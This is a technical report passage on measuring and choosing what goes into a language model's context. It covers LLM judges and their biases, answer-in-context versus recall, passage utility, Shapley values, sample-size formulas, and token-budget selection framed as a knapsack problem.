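Many outputs, such as a reply to a complaint, have no reference answer and no test to pass. Developers often ask another language model to grade them, either against a written rubric or by choosing the better of two answers.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, evaluated 21 models as judges, collecting about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks with known verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

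$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the judge's verdict matches the known verdict, and $p_e$ is how often the two would match by chance. A kappa of 0 means the judge does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

On MT-Bench, where people chose between two chatbot answers, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa's correction for chance explains only part of this gap, because with three verdicts and a chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The raw percentage leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the difference. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.875, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest.

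A judge can also be consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Stronger models generally had less position bias, though GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 still favoured one position by 8 to 9 percentage points. A fuller context can produce a longer answer, so a judge's preference for longer answers can bias comparisons between contexts. This preference was a serious problem in 2023 but had almost disappeared.

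Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before relying on a judge:

- report kappa or a similar measure beside the raw agreement;
- show each pair of answers in both orders and measure position bias;
- repeat the judgments at least three times;
- test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one about preference and one about correctness;
- if the judge is very consistent, confirm that its position bias is low.

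Results differ widely between fields. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for agents that respond to computer break-ins, split each task into checkpoints with a detailed rubric. A security expert graded 60 checkpoints, ten runs for each, without seeing the judges' scores, and agreed closely with them (correlation 0.96, weighted kappa 0.94).

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people grade legal analyses of human rights cases. The models agreed with one another on comprehensiveness more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. These correlations are low partly because the people disagreed with one another, which makes their average noisy. This suggests that it is safer to use a model judge to check whether an answer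 contains particular things than to rate its overall quality.

### Cost and delay

Developers should report the money and time spent choosing a context as well as answering from it. In one method, Pardawala and colleagues had a model rate every passage of the financial reports for relevance. Rating the passages once cost \$9.80, while producing answers for all four versions of the method cost \$3.98. The answering model was cheap, so the same selection step would be a smaller share of the total cost with an expensive one. A rating request took 1.57 seconds on average and an answering request 1.33 seconds, so selection can add noticeable delay even when it shortens the input.

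Some differences are easier to detect in cost than in task scores. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents on open models, found that a prompt cache that worked for one agent on one model failed for the same agent on another model. A few runs were enough to reveal the failure, but far too few to resolve the small differences in the agents' scores.

### Recall is measured too early

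Running the answering model on every candidate context takes a lot of compute, so developers often judge a retrieval system by its recall, the share of the needed items it returned. Recall@5, for example, is the share found in the top five results.

After retrieval, the program has to fit the retrieved text into the token budget before the model answers, and it may drop the passage that matters. Recall@5 stays the same when this happens, because it is measured on the retrieved documents and not on the text that the model reads.

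*Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) proposes instead measuring the packed text that the model receives. Its measure, answer-in-context, is 1 if that text contains a correct answer word for word, apart from small differences in form, and 0 otherwise.

The main experiment used 500 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document. Several packing methods each cut the retrieved text to 160 tokens, about one long paragraph, and Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answered from the result. Across 2,500 combinations of question and packing method, F1 averaged 0.596 when the answer was in the context and 0.123 when it was not. Answer-in-context correlated with F1 at 0.50, compared with 0.31 for recall@5.

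Answer-in-context explains variance in F1 that Recall@5 does not. In Bala's regression on 10,500 results from three random seeds, Recall@5 alone explained 8.5% of the variance, and adding answer-in-context raised this to 25.7%, an increase in $R^2$ of 0.17. The increase was 0.23 on MuSiQue and 0.27 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, two other multi-document datasets.

Bala also examined the cases where the retriever had found every needed document, and 27% of the packed contexts were still counted as lacking the answer. Average F1 was 0.61 when the answer survived packing and 0.20 when it did not. Some of the contexts counted as lacking the answer contained it in different words, so the true share of packing failures is below 27%.

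Two interventions tested whether the relationship is causal. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Bala's greedy packing method (covered later in the report) increased the share of needed documents represented in the context by 5.4 percentage points over a simpler method. Answer-in-context (−0.007) and F1 (−0.008, $p = 0.44$) hardly changed. The other intervention used LLMLingua-2, which compresses text by deleting individual words. Answer-in-context was 0.243 lower than with Bala's method, and F1 was 0.125 lower.

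Both results are consistent with the claim, but neither is conclusive. In the first, neither quantity changed, which is weak evidence that they are linked. In the second, deleting words also made the text harder to read, so missing answers may not explain all of the loss.

The answer-in-context rate also doesn't fully explain differences in F1. On one seed, simple packing had an answer-in-context rate of 0.590 and an F1 of 0.401, while Bala's method had 0.640 and 0.448. If F1 depended only on whether the answer was present, the extra 0.050 would raise F1 by $0.050 \times (0.596 - 0.123) = 0.024$. The actual gain was 0.047, about twice as much. Other properties of the packed text must have contributed, such as whether it included the supporting facts that lead to the answer.

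Several limits apply to the study as a whole:

- The correlations come from a 3-billion-parameter model. Bala tested packing methods on models of up to 32 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than frontier models.
- A budget of 160 tokens is tiny by the standards of working systems, and a larger budget leaves fewer answers out.
- String matching fails for long or paraphrased answers. For these, Bala offers a graded version, the largest share of the answer's words found close together in the context. On one set of expert questions, where the strict version was 0 every time, the graded version had a correlation of 0.32 with F1.
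- The calculation needs the correct answer, so it works only during development.

### Distraction at larger budgets

The opposite problem appears when the budget is large. Pardawala and colleagues avoided the fault that Bala identified by measuring recall on the final text given to the answering model. They used the BABILong benchmark, which hides a few relevant facts in the text of a book, and selected passages with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The answering model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, with its reasoning turned off.

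| Context given to the model | Share of needed facts included | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, 32,000 tokens | 0.838 | 46.2% |
| BM25, 64,000 tokens | 0.868 | 45.5% |
| BM25, 128,000 tokens | 0.921 | 39.5% |
| Full text, 218,000 to 254,000 tokens | 1.000 | 31.1% |

Larger contexts contained more of the needed facts but led to fewer correct answers. A developer who chose the context with the highest recall would therefore have picked the most expensive and least accurate one.

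Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, isolated the effect of distraction. They gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, which were weakly distracting in one condition and strongly distracting in the other. Standard retrieval metrics give both conditions the same score, but accuracy was 5.1 to 9.1 points lower with the strong distractors. The 70-billion-parameter model lost 6.8 points, more than some of the smaller models.

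Their alternative metric, UDCG, subtracts credit for distracting passages. For each passage $p_i$, they gave the model that passage alone and recorded the probability that it would answer the question instead of declining. This probability is the passage's utility $u_i$. It is positive if the passage contains the answer and negative if it does not. For $k$ passages, the score is

$$\text{UDCG} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} u_i^{+} + \frac{\gamma}{k}\sum_{i} u_i^{-}\right)$$

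where $u_i^{+}$ and $u_i^{-}$ are the positive and negative utilities, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma = 1/3$ worked well across their tests. Suppose the relevant passage has a utility of 0.9. With four distractors at −0.1 the score is 0.54, and with four at −0.9 it is 0.49. Recall would be 1 in both cases.

UDCG improved the correlation with answer accuracy by up to 36% over traditional metrics. It adds up scores for passages that the model read separately, so it cannot account for passages that repeat each other or are useful only together.

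Recall can substitute for accuracy in some settings. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) tested an agent that could keep only five facts in memory. An older model, FLAN-T5-large, answered 74.7% of questions correctly when given the one fact it needed and 73.7% when nine irrelevant facts were added. Because the irrelevant facts made so little difference, accuracy was roughly proportional to recall, and in about five in six of the agent's failures the needed fact never reached the model. A developer can check whether this holds by measuring accuracy only on questions where the needed fact is in the context. If that accuracy stays steady across methods and budgets, recall is a reasonable substitute. Otherwise, it is safer to discard weak candidates using the measures that take little compute and run the answering model on the rest.

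### Setting up a fair comparison

An experiment that compares two methods of choosing a context should give both the same candidate items. If one method has a better retriever, the experiment cannot separate the effects of retrieval and selection. For this reason, Bala gave every packing method the same passages with the same relevance scores.

The answering model should be the same too, and any conclusion applies only to that model until someone repeats the test with another. Bala's packing method scored 0.022 F1 higher than a hand-tuned alternative with a 3-billion-parameter model, 0.029 lower with a 14-billion one, and tied with it at 32 billion. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the ranking of coding agents reversed between models.

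Each method should have the same token budget, which the developer checks by counting the tokens in the final text. Reporting how much of the budget each method used is also useful. Provence, a tool that removes irrelevant sentences, scored 48.1% on BABILong at all three budgets. That was 17 points higher than the score with the full text, but only 1.9 points higher than BM25 at 32,000 tokens, a difference within the margin of error.

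Testing the model with an empty context as a control shows how many questions it can answer unaided, which was 15% on BABILong. Testing it with the full text shows whether selection is worth doing. A crude baseline is also useful. On the financial reports, keeping the beginning and end of the text regardless of the question scored 78.7% at 32,000 tokens, above the full text (72.4%) and every more sophisticated method.

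A comparison of token budgets should use the same questions at each budget. Pardawala and colleagues tested each budget only on financial documents longer than that budget, which left 75 questions at 32,000 tokens and 51 at 128,000. They warn that differences between budgets on this test partly reflect the change in questions.

Finally, the developer should compare the methods on tasks that were not used to design or tune either one. Gains on the tuning tasks can disappear on new ones, as later experiments with automatically written contexts show. Trying many variations can also produce an apparent gain by chance. Bala made 14 comparisons with the hand-tuned rival, found one significant win and one significant loss, and acknowledges that chance would produce roughly one win.

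### Differences between identical runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 agent setups ten times each on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 runs in total. Depending on the setup, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature to 0, which should make it choose the most likely token every time, did not remove the variation. Small numerical differences in the computation can change one token, and the agent then takes a different path. In one example, two runs matched for 93 tokens, then the first searched a single file and the second searched a whole directory. Only the second fixed the bug.

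Single answers vary much less than agent runs. In Pardawala and colleagues' BABILong test, each method's score changed by less than 1.5 points across three seeds. Repeated runs are therefore most important for agents, where small differences can grow during a run. Bjarnason and colleagues' agents all kept their full history, so their study does not show how much variation compaction adds.

Other studies of agents found similar instability. Across four tasks in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of configurations finished in some runs and not in others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases, and 16 cases passed in some runs and failed in others. The study also used model judges, but most of the variation in its overall score came from whether the agent completed the task.

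### How many tasks are enough

If an agent attempts the same tasks with both contexts, the developer can make a paired comparison, task by task. For each task, let $D$ be 1 if the agent succeeds only with the new context, −1 if it succeeds only with the old one, and 0 if the result is the same. The average of $D$ is the difference in success rates, $\delta$. If the results differ on a share $d$ of tasks, $D^2$ averages $d$, so the variance of $D$ is $d - \delta^2$.

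Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of tasks needed:

$$N = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \, (d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

At a 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$, the $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 and the squared sum is 7.85. Suppose a developer wants to detect a gain of 3 points and the contexts disagree on 20% of tasks. The variance is $0.20 - 0.03^2 = 0.1991$, so

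$$N = \frac{7.85 \times 0.1991}{0.0009} \approx 1{,}740$$

The new context alone would succeed on about 200 of these tasks, and the old context alone on about 148. McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the results differ, gives $(200 - 148)^2 / (200 + 148) = 7.8$, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

| Gain to detect | Contexts disagree on 10% of tasks | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
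| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,690 | 23,540 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |

Pairing greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. If the developer tested each context on different tasks, detecting the same 3-point difference in success rate (70% versus 73%) would take about 3,550 tasks per context. On public leaderboard data, Kotawala also found that the paired formula needed less than half as many tasks as the unpaired one in the median case. Multiplying the result from some popular calculators by a correction for pairing gives only about half the number of tasks required.

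Many published experiments use around 500 tasks, enough to reliably detect a gain of about 5.6 percentage points when the two contexts lead to different outcomes on 20% of tasks. For scores that are not binary, such as F1, developers can use a paired bootstrap. This method resamples the tasks thousands of times, keeping each pair of results together, and checks how often the difference changes sign.

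The formula assumes that the tasks are independent and that the developer makes one comparison. Neither is always true:

- Tasks often come in groups, such as several questions about one document. In one of Pardawala and colleagues' tests, 870 observations came from only ten families of questions, and the 95% interval for a score of 27.4% ran from 17.7% to 43.1%.
- Kotawala calculates that making 40 comparisons under a strict correction for multiple tests roughly doubles the number of tasks that each one needs.

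Repeated runs do not replace additional tasks. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true difference from task to task and $\omega^2$ is the variance due to chance in each run, then the difference measured on a task with $r$ runs has variance $\tau^2 + \omega^2/r$. More runs reduce only the second term. The right number of runs and tasks depends on the question. To show that one agent is 2 points better than another on a fixed set of 500 problems, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that each agent needs about nine full runs. For a single task, *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimated that 21 runs were needed to detect a model upgrade and 39 to 113 to separate the agents.

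### Declaring, intervening, measuring and reporting

Qiu, whose definition of a context's value compares it with a stated baseline, also sets out a four-step protocol for estimating that value:

1. Declare the tasks, the model version, the units of context under test, the text that will replace them in the baseline, the scoring method, and the budgets for training, for computation at each decision and for supplying context.
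2. Intervene on one part of the context system, such as the amount of text it retrieves, at several levels of spending, with random assignment or matched tasks.
3. Measure the quality of the results at each level, with uncertainty intervals, to produce a curve of utility against cost.
4. Report the extra utility per unit of cost, along with the curve itself.

Suppose the router company wants to test its support assistant with 5, 10 and 20 passages per question. Before starting, it would fix the model and the scoring rule and set 5 passages as the baseline. It would run the same questions at all three levels and record the accuracy, tokens, cost and delay for each. If the assistant can also search the manuals itself, the company should count its searches. An assistant that searches more often when it has more passages also uses more computation, and some of the gain may come from the searching.

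Qiu's reporting checklist includes the number of tokens the model received, listed separately from the size of its context window. It also includes the costs of storage, retrieval and maintenance, the average number of actions per decision, and the delay between a change in the world and its appearance in the context. Qiu advises against combining these into one score.

The protocol includes an optional measure called decision-relevance density, the share of context units whose replacement lowers utility by more than a set amount. The same information can have different densities depending on how it is divided into units. If two of a context's ten paragraphs are essential, the density is 20% when each paragraph is a unit, but 40% when the paragraphs are grouped into five pairs and the essential two are in different pairs. Densities are therefore comparable only between experiments that divide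 the context in the same way.

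## Estimating what a single item contributes

A program that assembles a context chooses among items such as passages, memories and instructions. To choose well, it needs an estimate of how much each item would improve the result. Comparing two finished contexts gives only the combined effect of all the items that differ between them.

### Similarity, relevance and utility

A retriever's similarity score measures how closely a passage resembles the query. People judge a passage relevant if it deals with the subject of the question. Utility is how much the passage improves the outcome. Suppose a customer asks why the light on a router is blinking red. A forum post repeating the question is very similar to the query but contains no answer. The manual's page on light signals is relevant, but it has no utility for a model that learned the signals in training.

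*Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between relevance and utility to a 1971 paper by William Cooper, who used "utility" to mean usefulness to the person searching. Now that language models read the retrieved text, Zhang, Tang and colleagues propose judging it by its effect on the model's answers. A program can measure this effect more easily than a person's satisfaction.

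Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the utility of a passage $d$ for a model $\mathcal{L}$ on a question $q$ as

$$u(d; \mathcal{L}, q) = \text{Acc}(\mathcal{L}(q, d)) - \text{Acc}(\mathcal{L}(q, \varnothing))$$

where Acc is 1 if the model's response contains the correct answer and 0 if it does not, and $\varnothing$ means that the model has no passage. For a single question, the utility is therefore 1, 0 or −1. A passage scores 1 only if the model could not answer without it, the passage has the missing information, and the model manages to use it. The definition covers correctness alone, so a passage that lets the user verify an answer the model already knew scores 0.

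### Utility depends on the answering model

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a passage that is useful to one model is useful to every model. For each question, they retrieved 20 passages, gave them one at a time to four open models, and recorded which passages had positive utility for which model. Each model then answered the questions again, using either the passages that had been useful to it or those that had been useful to another model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

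| Passages given to the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 24.7 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| All 20 retrieved | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 64.1 |
| Chosen by people | 70.5 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 73.6 |
| Useful to Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 55.0 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Useful to Qwen3 8B | 65.9 | 74.6 | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| Useful to the model itself | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 78.4 |

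Every model did best with the passages that were useful to that model. Qwen3 8B did worse with the passages useful to Llama than with all 20 unfiltered passages. Passages chosen by people came second for all four models, which makes them a reasonable choice when several models share one retriever.

The last row is an upper bound, because the researchers used the correct answers to pick the passages and then tested the models on the same questions. Part of the gap between models comes from what each one has memorised. Under the definition, no passage can have positive utility for a question that Llama can answer unaided, so Llama's list for it is empty. Qwen may not know the answer, but it would get no passages from Llama's list.

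On Natural Questions and on MS MARCO, a set of Bing queries, only about half of the passages that people chose counted as useful to a given model. The useful ones had lower perplexity, meaning their wording was more predictable to the model. This is a correlation, but it suggests that two passages with the same facts can differ in utility because one is easier for the model to process.

### Passages that do harm

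A passage has negative utility when it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Such losses are easy to miss in an average. With 20 retrieved passages, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 36.2% to 58.1%. It gained 27.2 points on questions it had got wrong without retrieval, but lost 5.3 points on those it had got right, because it now answered only 85.4% of them correctly. On 2WikiQA, whose questions combine several facts, it kept only 62.9% of the answers it had got right without retrieval.

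The most harmful passages tend to be those that look useful. Trappolini and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which random passages had no effect on answers, while passages on the right subject that lacked the answer made them worse. They also cite work in which irrelevant passages from strong retrievers did more damage than those from weak retrievers. A better retriever can therefore raise the average relevance of the results while making the remaining mistakes more harmful.

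Their signed measure of utility, which is negative for passages that make a model more likely to answer but don't contain the answer, can also guide selection. They retrieved 25 passages per question and chose five in two ways. The first method put relevant passages first and broke ties by retrieval score. The second ranked passages by signed utility, which also puts relevant passages first but fills the remaining places with the least distracting ones. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ranking by utility raised correct answers from 78.4% to 80.2%, cut wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0%, and increased how often the model declined to answer from 12.1% to 16.7%. All six models showed the same pattern. Both methods used relevance labels from a judge that had seen the correct answer, so a live system would do less well.

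### Three ways to test an item

Let $v(S)$ be the quality of the model's output when its context contains the set of items $S$, and let $N$ be the full set of $n$ candidates. An experimenter can measure the contribution of item $i$ in three ways:

- Testing it alone gives $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$, which is the definition of utility used above.
- Removing it from the full set gives $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, known as the leave-one-out score.
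- Averaging its effect over every order in which the items could be added gives the Shapley value.

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Its formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the gain from adding the item to the set $S$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the items in $S$ come before it. The values of all the items add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the total gain from the full set. Two items get equal values if they add the same gain to every set that contains neither of them.

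Suppose the question is where to find the reset button on a customer's router. One item is an order record showing that the customer bought the R200 model, and the other is a manual entry saying that the R200's button is under the left foot. Neither item answers the question without the other, so $v$ is 0 with one item and 1 with both. Each item scores 0 when tested alone, but has a leave-one-out score of 1 because removing it leaves the question unanswerable. In each of the two possible orderings, the first item adds 0 and the second adds 1, so both items have a Shapley value of 1/2.

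Now suppose the two items are copies of the same manual entry, and either is enough to answer the question. Each scores 1 alone. Removing one leaves the other, so both have a leave-one-out score of 0. In each ordering the first copy adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each copy's Shapley value is again 1/2.

| Pair of items | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
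| Useful only together | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | Keep both |
| Duplicates | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | Keep one |
| Each answers half the question | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Keep both |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | Drop both |

No single column leads to the best choice in every row. A program that drops every item scoring 0 on its own would discard the order record and the manual entry along with the irrelevant text. If it dropped items with a leave-one-out score of 0, it would delete both duplicates. Shapley values avoid these two errors, but they are the same for the first three pairs, so a program using them could not detect that one duplicate is unnecessary.

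Testing items both alone and by removal distinguishes the four pairs, but it can fail on larger groups. Suppose the context has the manual entry and two copies of the order record. Each copy scores 0 alone, because the answer also needs the manual entry, and 0 when removed, because the other copy remains. The order record therefore looks worthless by both tests, although the answer depends on it. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the manual entry and 1/6 for each copy.

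These cases also occur in practice. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found two overlapping units in the instructions that an agent used for spreadsheet tasks. Removing either one barely changed the agent's score, but removing both caused a clear drop.

An item's contribution depends on what else is in the context, so methods for choosing a set often recalculate each item's marginal gain as the set grows. This works best when an item's gain shrinks as other items are added.

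### What the tests cost

All three tests run the answering model on different contexts, but the number and length of the runs differ greatly. The table covers one question with 20 candidate items of 200 tokens each. It uses Claude Fable 5.2's standard price of \$8 per million input tokens and excludes the tokens in the question and the model's output.

| Test | Calls to the answering model | Calls for 20 items | Input tokens | Cost |
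|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each item alone | $n + 1$ | 21 | 4,000 | \$0.03 |
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | 21 | 80,000 | \$0.64 |
| Shapley value, 50 sampled orderings | $50(n - 1) + 2$ | 952 | 1.9 million | \$15 |
| Shapley value, exact | $2^n$ | 1,048,576 | 2.1 billion | \$16,800 |

Testing items alone takes by far the least compute, because each call contains only one item. Repeating each run to average out random variation multiplies the compute required.

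Sampling makes Shapley values affordable by using some of the orderings instead of all of them. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, give a guarantee for the resulting error. If $v$ lies between 0 and $B$ and the program samples $M$ orderings, then with probability $1 - \delta$ every estimate is within

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}$$

of the true value. With 20 items, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 50 orderings guarantee an error of at most 0.52, which is too large to separate most items. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would take about 1,340 orderings. The bound covers the worst case and actual errors are usually smaller, but a ranking from 50 orderings is still rough.

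Besides costing money, each test requires the correct answer, which a live system does not have. The system therefore has to predict utility for new questions.

### Asking a model to predict utility

One option is to ask the answering model which passages it would find useful. Zhang and colleagues compared several versions of this. In the best version overall, the model drafted an answer from all 20 passages, then used the draft to select the useful passages from the full list. This takes two extra calls per question. On six datasets, the four models' selections agreed only moderately with the passages that had actually helped them, with overall F1 scores between 50% and 54%. Ranking passages by the model's attention weights did worse than leaving them in the retriever's order.

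The selections improved answers slightly. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 59.5% over the six datasets, and Qwen3 8B's from 59.9% to 61.4%. The models also did better with selections from a stronger model than with their own. On 2WikiQA, Llama scored 36.4% with its own selections, 41.3% with Qwen3 32B's, and 55.7% with the passages that had tested as useful to it. A model therefore seems to select what would help models in general but miss much of what would help it in particular.

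Guan, Zhao and Deng (2026), in *Decision-Aware Memory Cards*, apply a similar idea to agents. Their Counterfactual-Inspired Context Layer asks a judge model to consider what the agent would do next with an item and without it. The judge returns four numbers between 0 and 1: how much the item would change the next action ($a$), how necessary it is to success ($m$), how much it would improve the expected outcome ($g$), and the risk that it would mislead the agent ($r$). The item's score is

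$$s = 0.34a + 0.26m + 0.28g - 0.22r - 0.08c$$

where $c$ is a cost that rises with the item's length and risk, up to a maximum of 1.

One test of the method used 50 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. BM25, which matches words, proposed 50 files for each problem, and Qwen3.6-Plus judged each file separately, in 2,500 calls. A correct file came first for 78% of problems after the judging, compared with 58% before. Fifty problems are just enough to detect a difference of this size reliably if the two rankings disagreed on no more than about 30% of them. The share of correct files in the top ten hardly changed (0.714 and 0.716), so the judge helped by moving correct files to the top of the list. The test did not measure whether agents then fixed more bugs.

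The formula's hand-picked weights count any change to the agent's next action in an item's favour, even a change for the worse. Suppose a 500-token item is certain to change the action and to mislead ($a = r = 1$, $m = g = 0$). Its cost term is 0.7 and its score is $0.34 - 0.22 - 0.056 = 0.064$. An item of the same length that has no effect scores −0.04, so it ranks below the misleading one. This may help explain why, in the researchers' tests with outdated material, the method selected a stale item about 70% of the time, although it ranked the correct item higher.

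On one of the two artificial test sets, similarity search chose better items than the new method at a budget of 120 tokens (F1 of 0.525 against 0.425). A judge's prediction is therefore not always better than similarity, and a developer should compare the two on the task at hand.

### Training a small model to predict utility

Calling a judge model on every candidate is slow when there are many. A much smaller network can learn to predict each candidate's contribution instead.

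Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering*, trained a small model to predict how useful a passage is for answering questions that need facts from several passages. They first asked OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to answer each training question and cite the passages it used at each step. GPT-4o then read this reasoning and rated every passage from 1, for unused, to 5, for essential. A passage that helps only in combination with another can get a high rating, because the reasoning contains both. Finally, they trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019, to predict the rating from the question and a single passage. The large models are needed only for training, and scoring a passage afterwards takes one pass through the small model.

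The table compares the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference when this model selected the passages and when GPT-4o, without special training, selected them by scoring their relevance.

| Dataset | GPT-4o relevance scores | Trained utility model |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| MuSiQue | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 61.8 | 79.4 |

On MuSiQue, the trained model ranked 73% of the needed passages in its top five, compared with 50% for GPT-4o, but the answers were no better. The small model scores one passage at a time, so a passage's score cannot depend on what else is in the context. In these datasets, the partner of a needed passage is always among the candidates. If a live retriever misses the order record, the manual entry will still score high even though it no longer helps.

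Chen and colleagues train a 3-million-parameter network on sets of sentences to estimate $v(S)$ for any set from the embeddings of the query and the sentences. They then compute Shapley values from 50 sampled orderings. All the evaluations run on this network, so the method makes no calls to the answering model. It scored the sentences for 612 questions in 2.5 seconds, not counting the embedding step.

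When the method cut HotpotQA contexts to about half their length, GPT-5.4's answers had an F1 of 0.830, compared with 0.845 for the full text, 0.813 for the existing tool Provence and 0.791 for BM25. These results come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The network learns from sentences that people marked as supporting the answer, so it predicts what people find relevant, not what helps a particular model. Chen and colleagues chose this to get a ranking that works across models. The drawback shows on MuSiQue, which labels whole paragraphs as supporting, including sentences that don't help. The network learned to reproduce those labels. It ranked the marked sentences above the others 94.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for Provence, but the best version trained on MuSiQue led to a lower F1 than Provence (0.565 against 0.590).

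Their comparison with leave-one-out scores from the same network shows when Shapley values are worth the extra computation. On HotpotQA, the two methods ranked sentences almost equally well (0.784 for Shapley values and 0.779 for leave-one-out), and leave-one-out took less than half the time. They differed in a constructed example about the dose of a painkiller, where two sentences gave the current dose of 8 mg. Leave-one-out scored these sentences 0 and 0.1, about the same as a sentence on hallway lighting, while their Shapley values were 0.7 and 0.8. Leave-one-out is therefore a sensible choice if the program removes duplicates first, but risky otherwise.

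### Valuing instructions that an agent reuses

Estimates that take a lot of computation are easier to justify for text that an agent will load many times. Li and colleagues estimate how much the parts of a skill contribute. A skill is a file of rules, examples and scripts that tells an agent how to do a type of task. They run the actual agent on tasks with known results, so their estimates measure utility directly.

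A skill's parts depend on one another. If the experimenter deletes a script but leaves the rule that refers to it, the agent's score reflects a broken document. The method therefore uses only orderings in which every part comes after the parts it needs and sections stay together. It also measures each part's value twice, once with missing text deleted and once with missing text replaced by neutral filler of the same length. The filler version isolates the value of the content, and the difference between the two results is the effect of the part's length. If a rule adds 5 points with filler and only 2 with deletion, its length lowers the score by 3 points, and the developer should shorten the rule instead of removing it.

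For a skill with 50 parts, 40 tasks, 10 orderings and both versions, a direct calculation would need $2 \times 10 \times 51 \times 40 = 40{,}800$ agent runs. Li and colleagues reduce this to

$$R = Kb\,\big[4 + 2\gamma(n - 2)\big]$$

runs, where $K$ is the number of orderings and $b$ is the number of tasks per ordering. Every step in an ordering uses the same few tasks, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. The program also stops adding parts once the score is close to that of the full skill, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of steps it still has to run. With $b = 8$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the total is 1,856 runs. Each run is a complete task, which in one of their benchmarks can take up to 50 turns.

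They tested the values on four benchmarks by removing parts, starting with the least valuable, and measuring the agent's score on new tasks. Shapley values preserved performance best, with an area under the score curve 0.026 higher than leave-one-out scores, 0.049 higher than a GPT-5.5 judge and 0.082 higher than random removal.

Li and colleagues then had a model rewrite each skill using the estimated values. The new versions had 69% of the original tokens on average, and scores fell by an average of 1.3 points. They describe the compression as lossless because none of the four score changes was statistically significant. However, with only 62 to 140 tasks per benchmark, the 95% intervals include losses as large as 5 to 14.5 points, depending on the benchmark.

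## Choosing a set of items within a token budget

After scoring the candidate items, the program has to choose a set of them to put in the context. Many systems rank and truncate, sorting the items by score and adding them from the top until the token budget is full. This takes almost no computation, but it ignores the length of each item and any overlap between items.

### The knapsack problem

Suppose that item $i$ has a value $v_i$ and a length of $c_i$ tokens, and that the token budget is $T$. If the values simply add up, the best set $S$ is the solution to

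$$\max_{S} \sum_{i \in S} v_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} c_i \le T$$

Choosing the items with the highest total value that fit within a token budget is a knapsack problem, named after the task of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable objects. Adding items in order of value can give a poor result. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, this method would choose a 900-token passage worth 6 over three 300-token passages worth 4 each, even though the three together also take 900 tokens and are worth 12.

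With $n$ candidates there are $2^n$ possible sets. For 20 passages that is about a million, which a computer can check in seconds if a simple formula gives the value of each set. For 50 passages it is about $10^{15}$. A program that selects single sentences may have hundreds of candidates.

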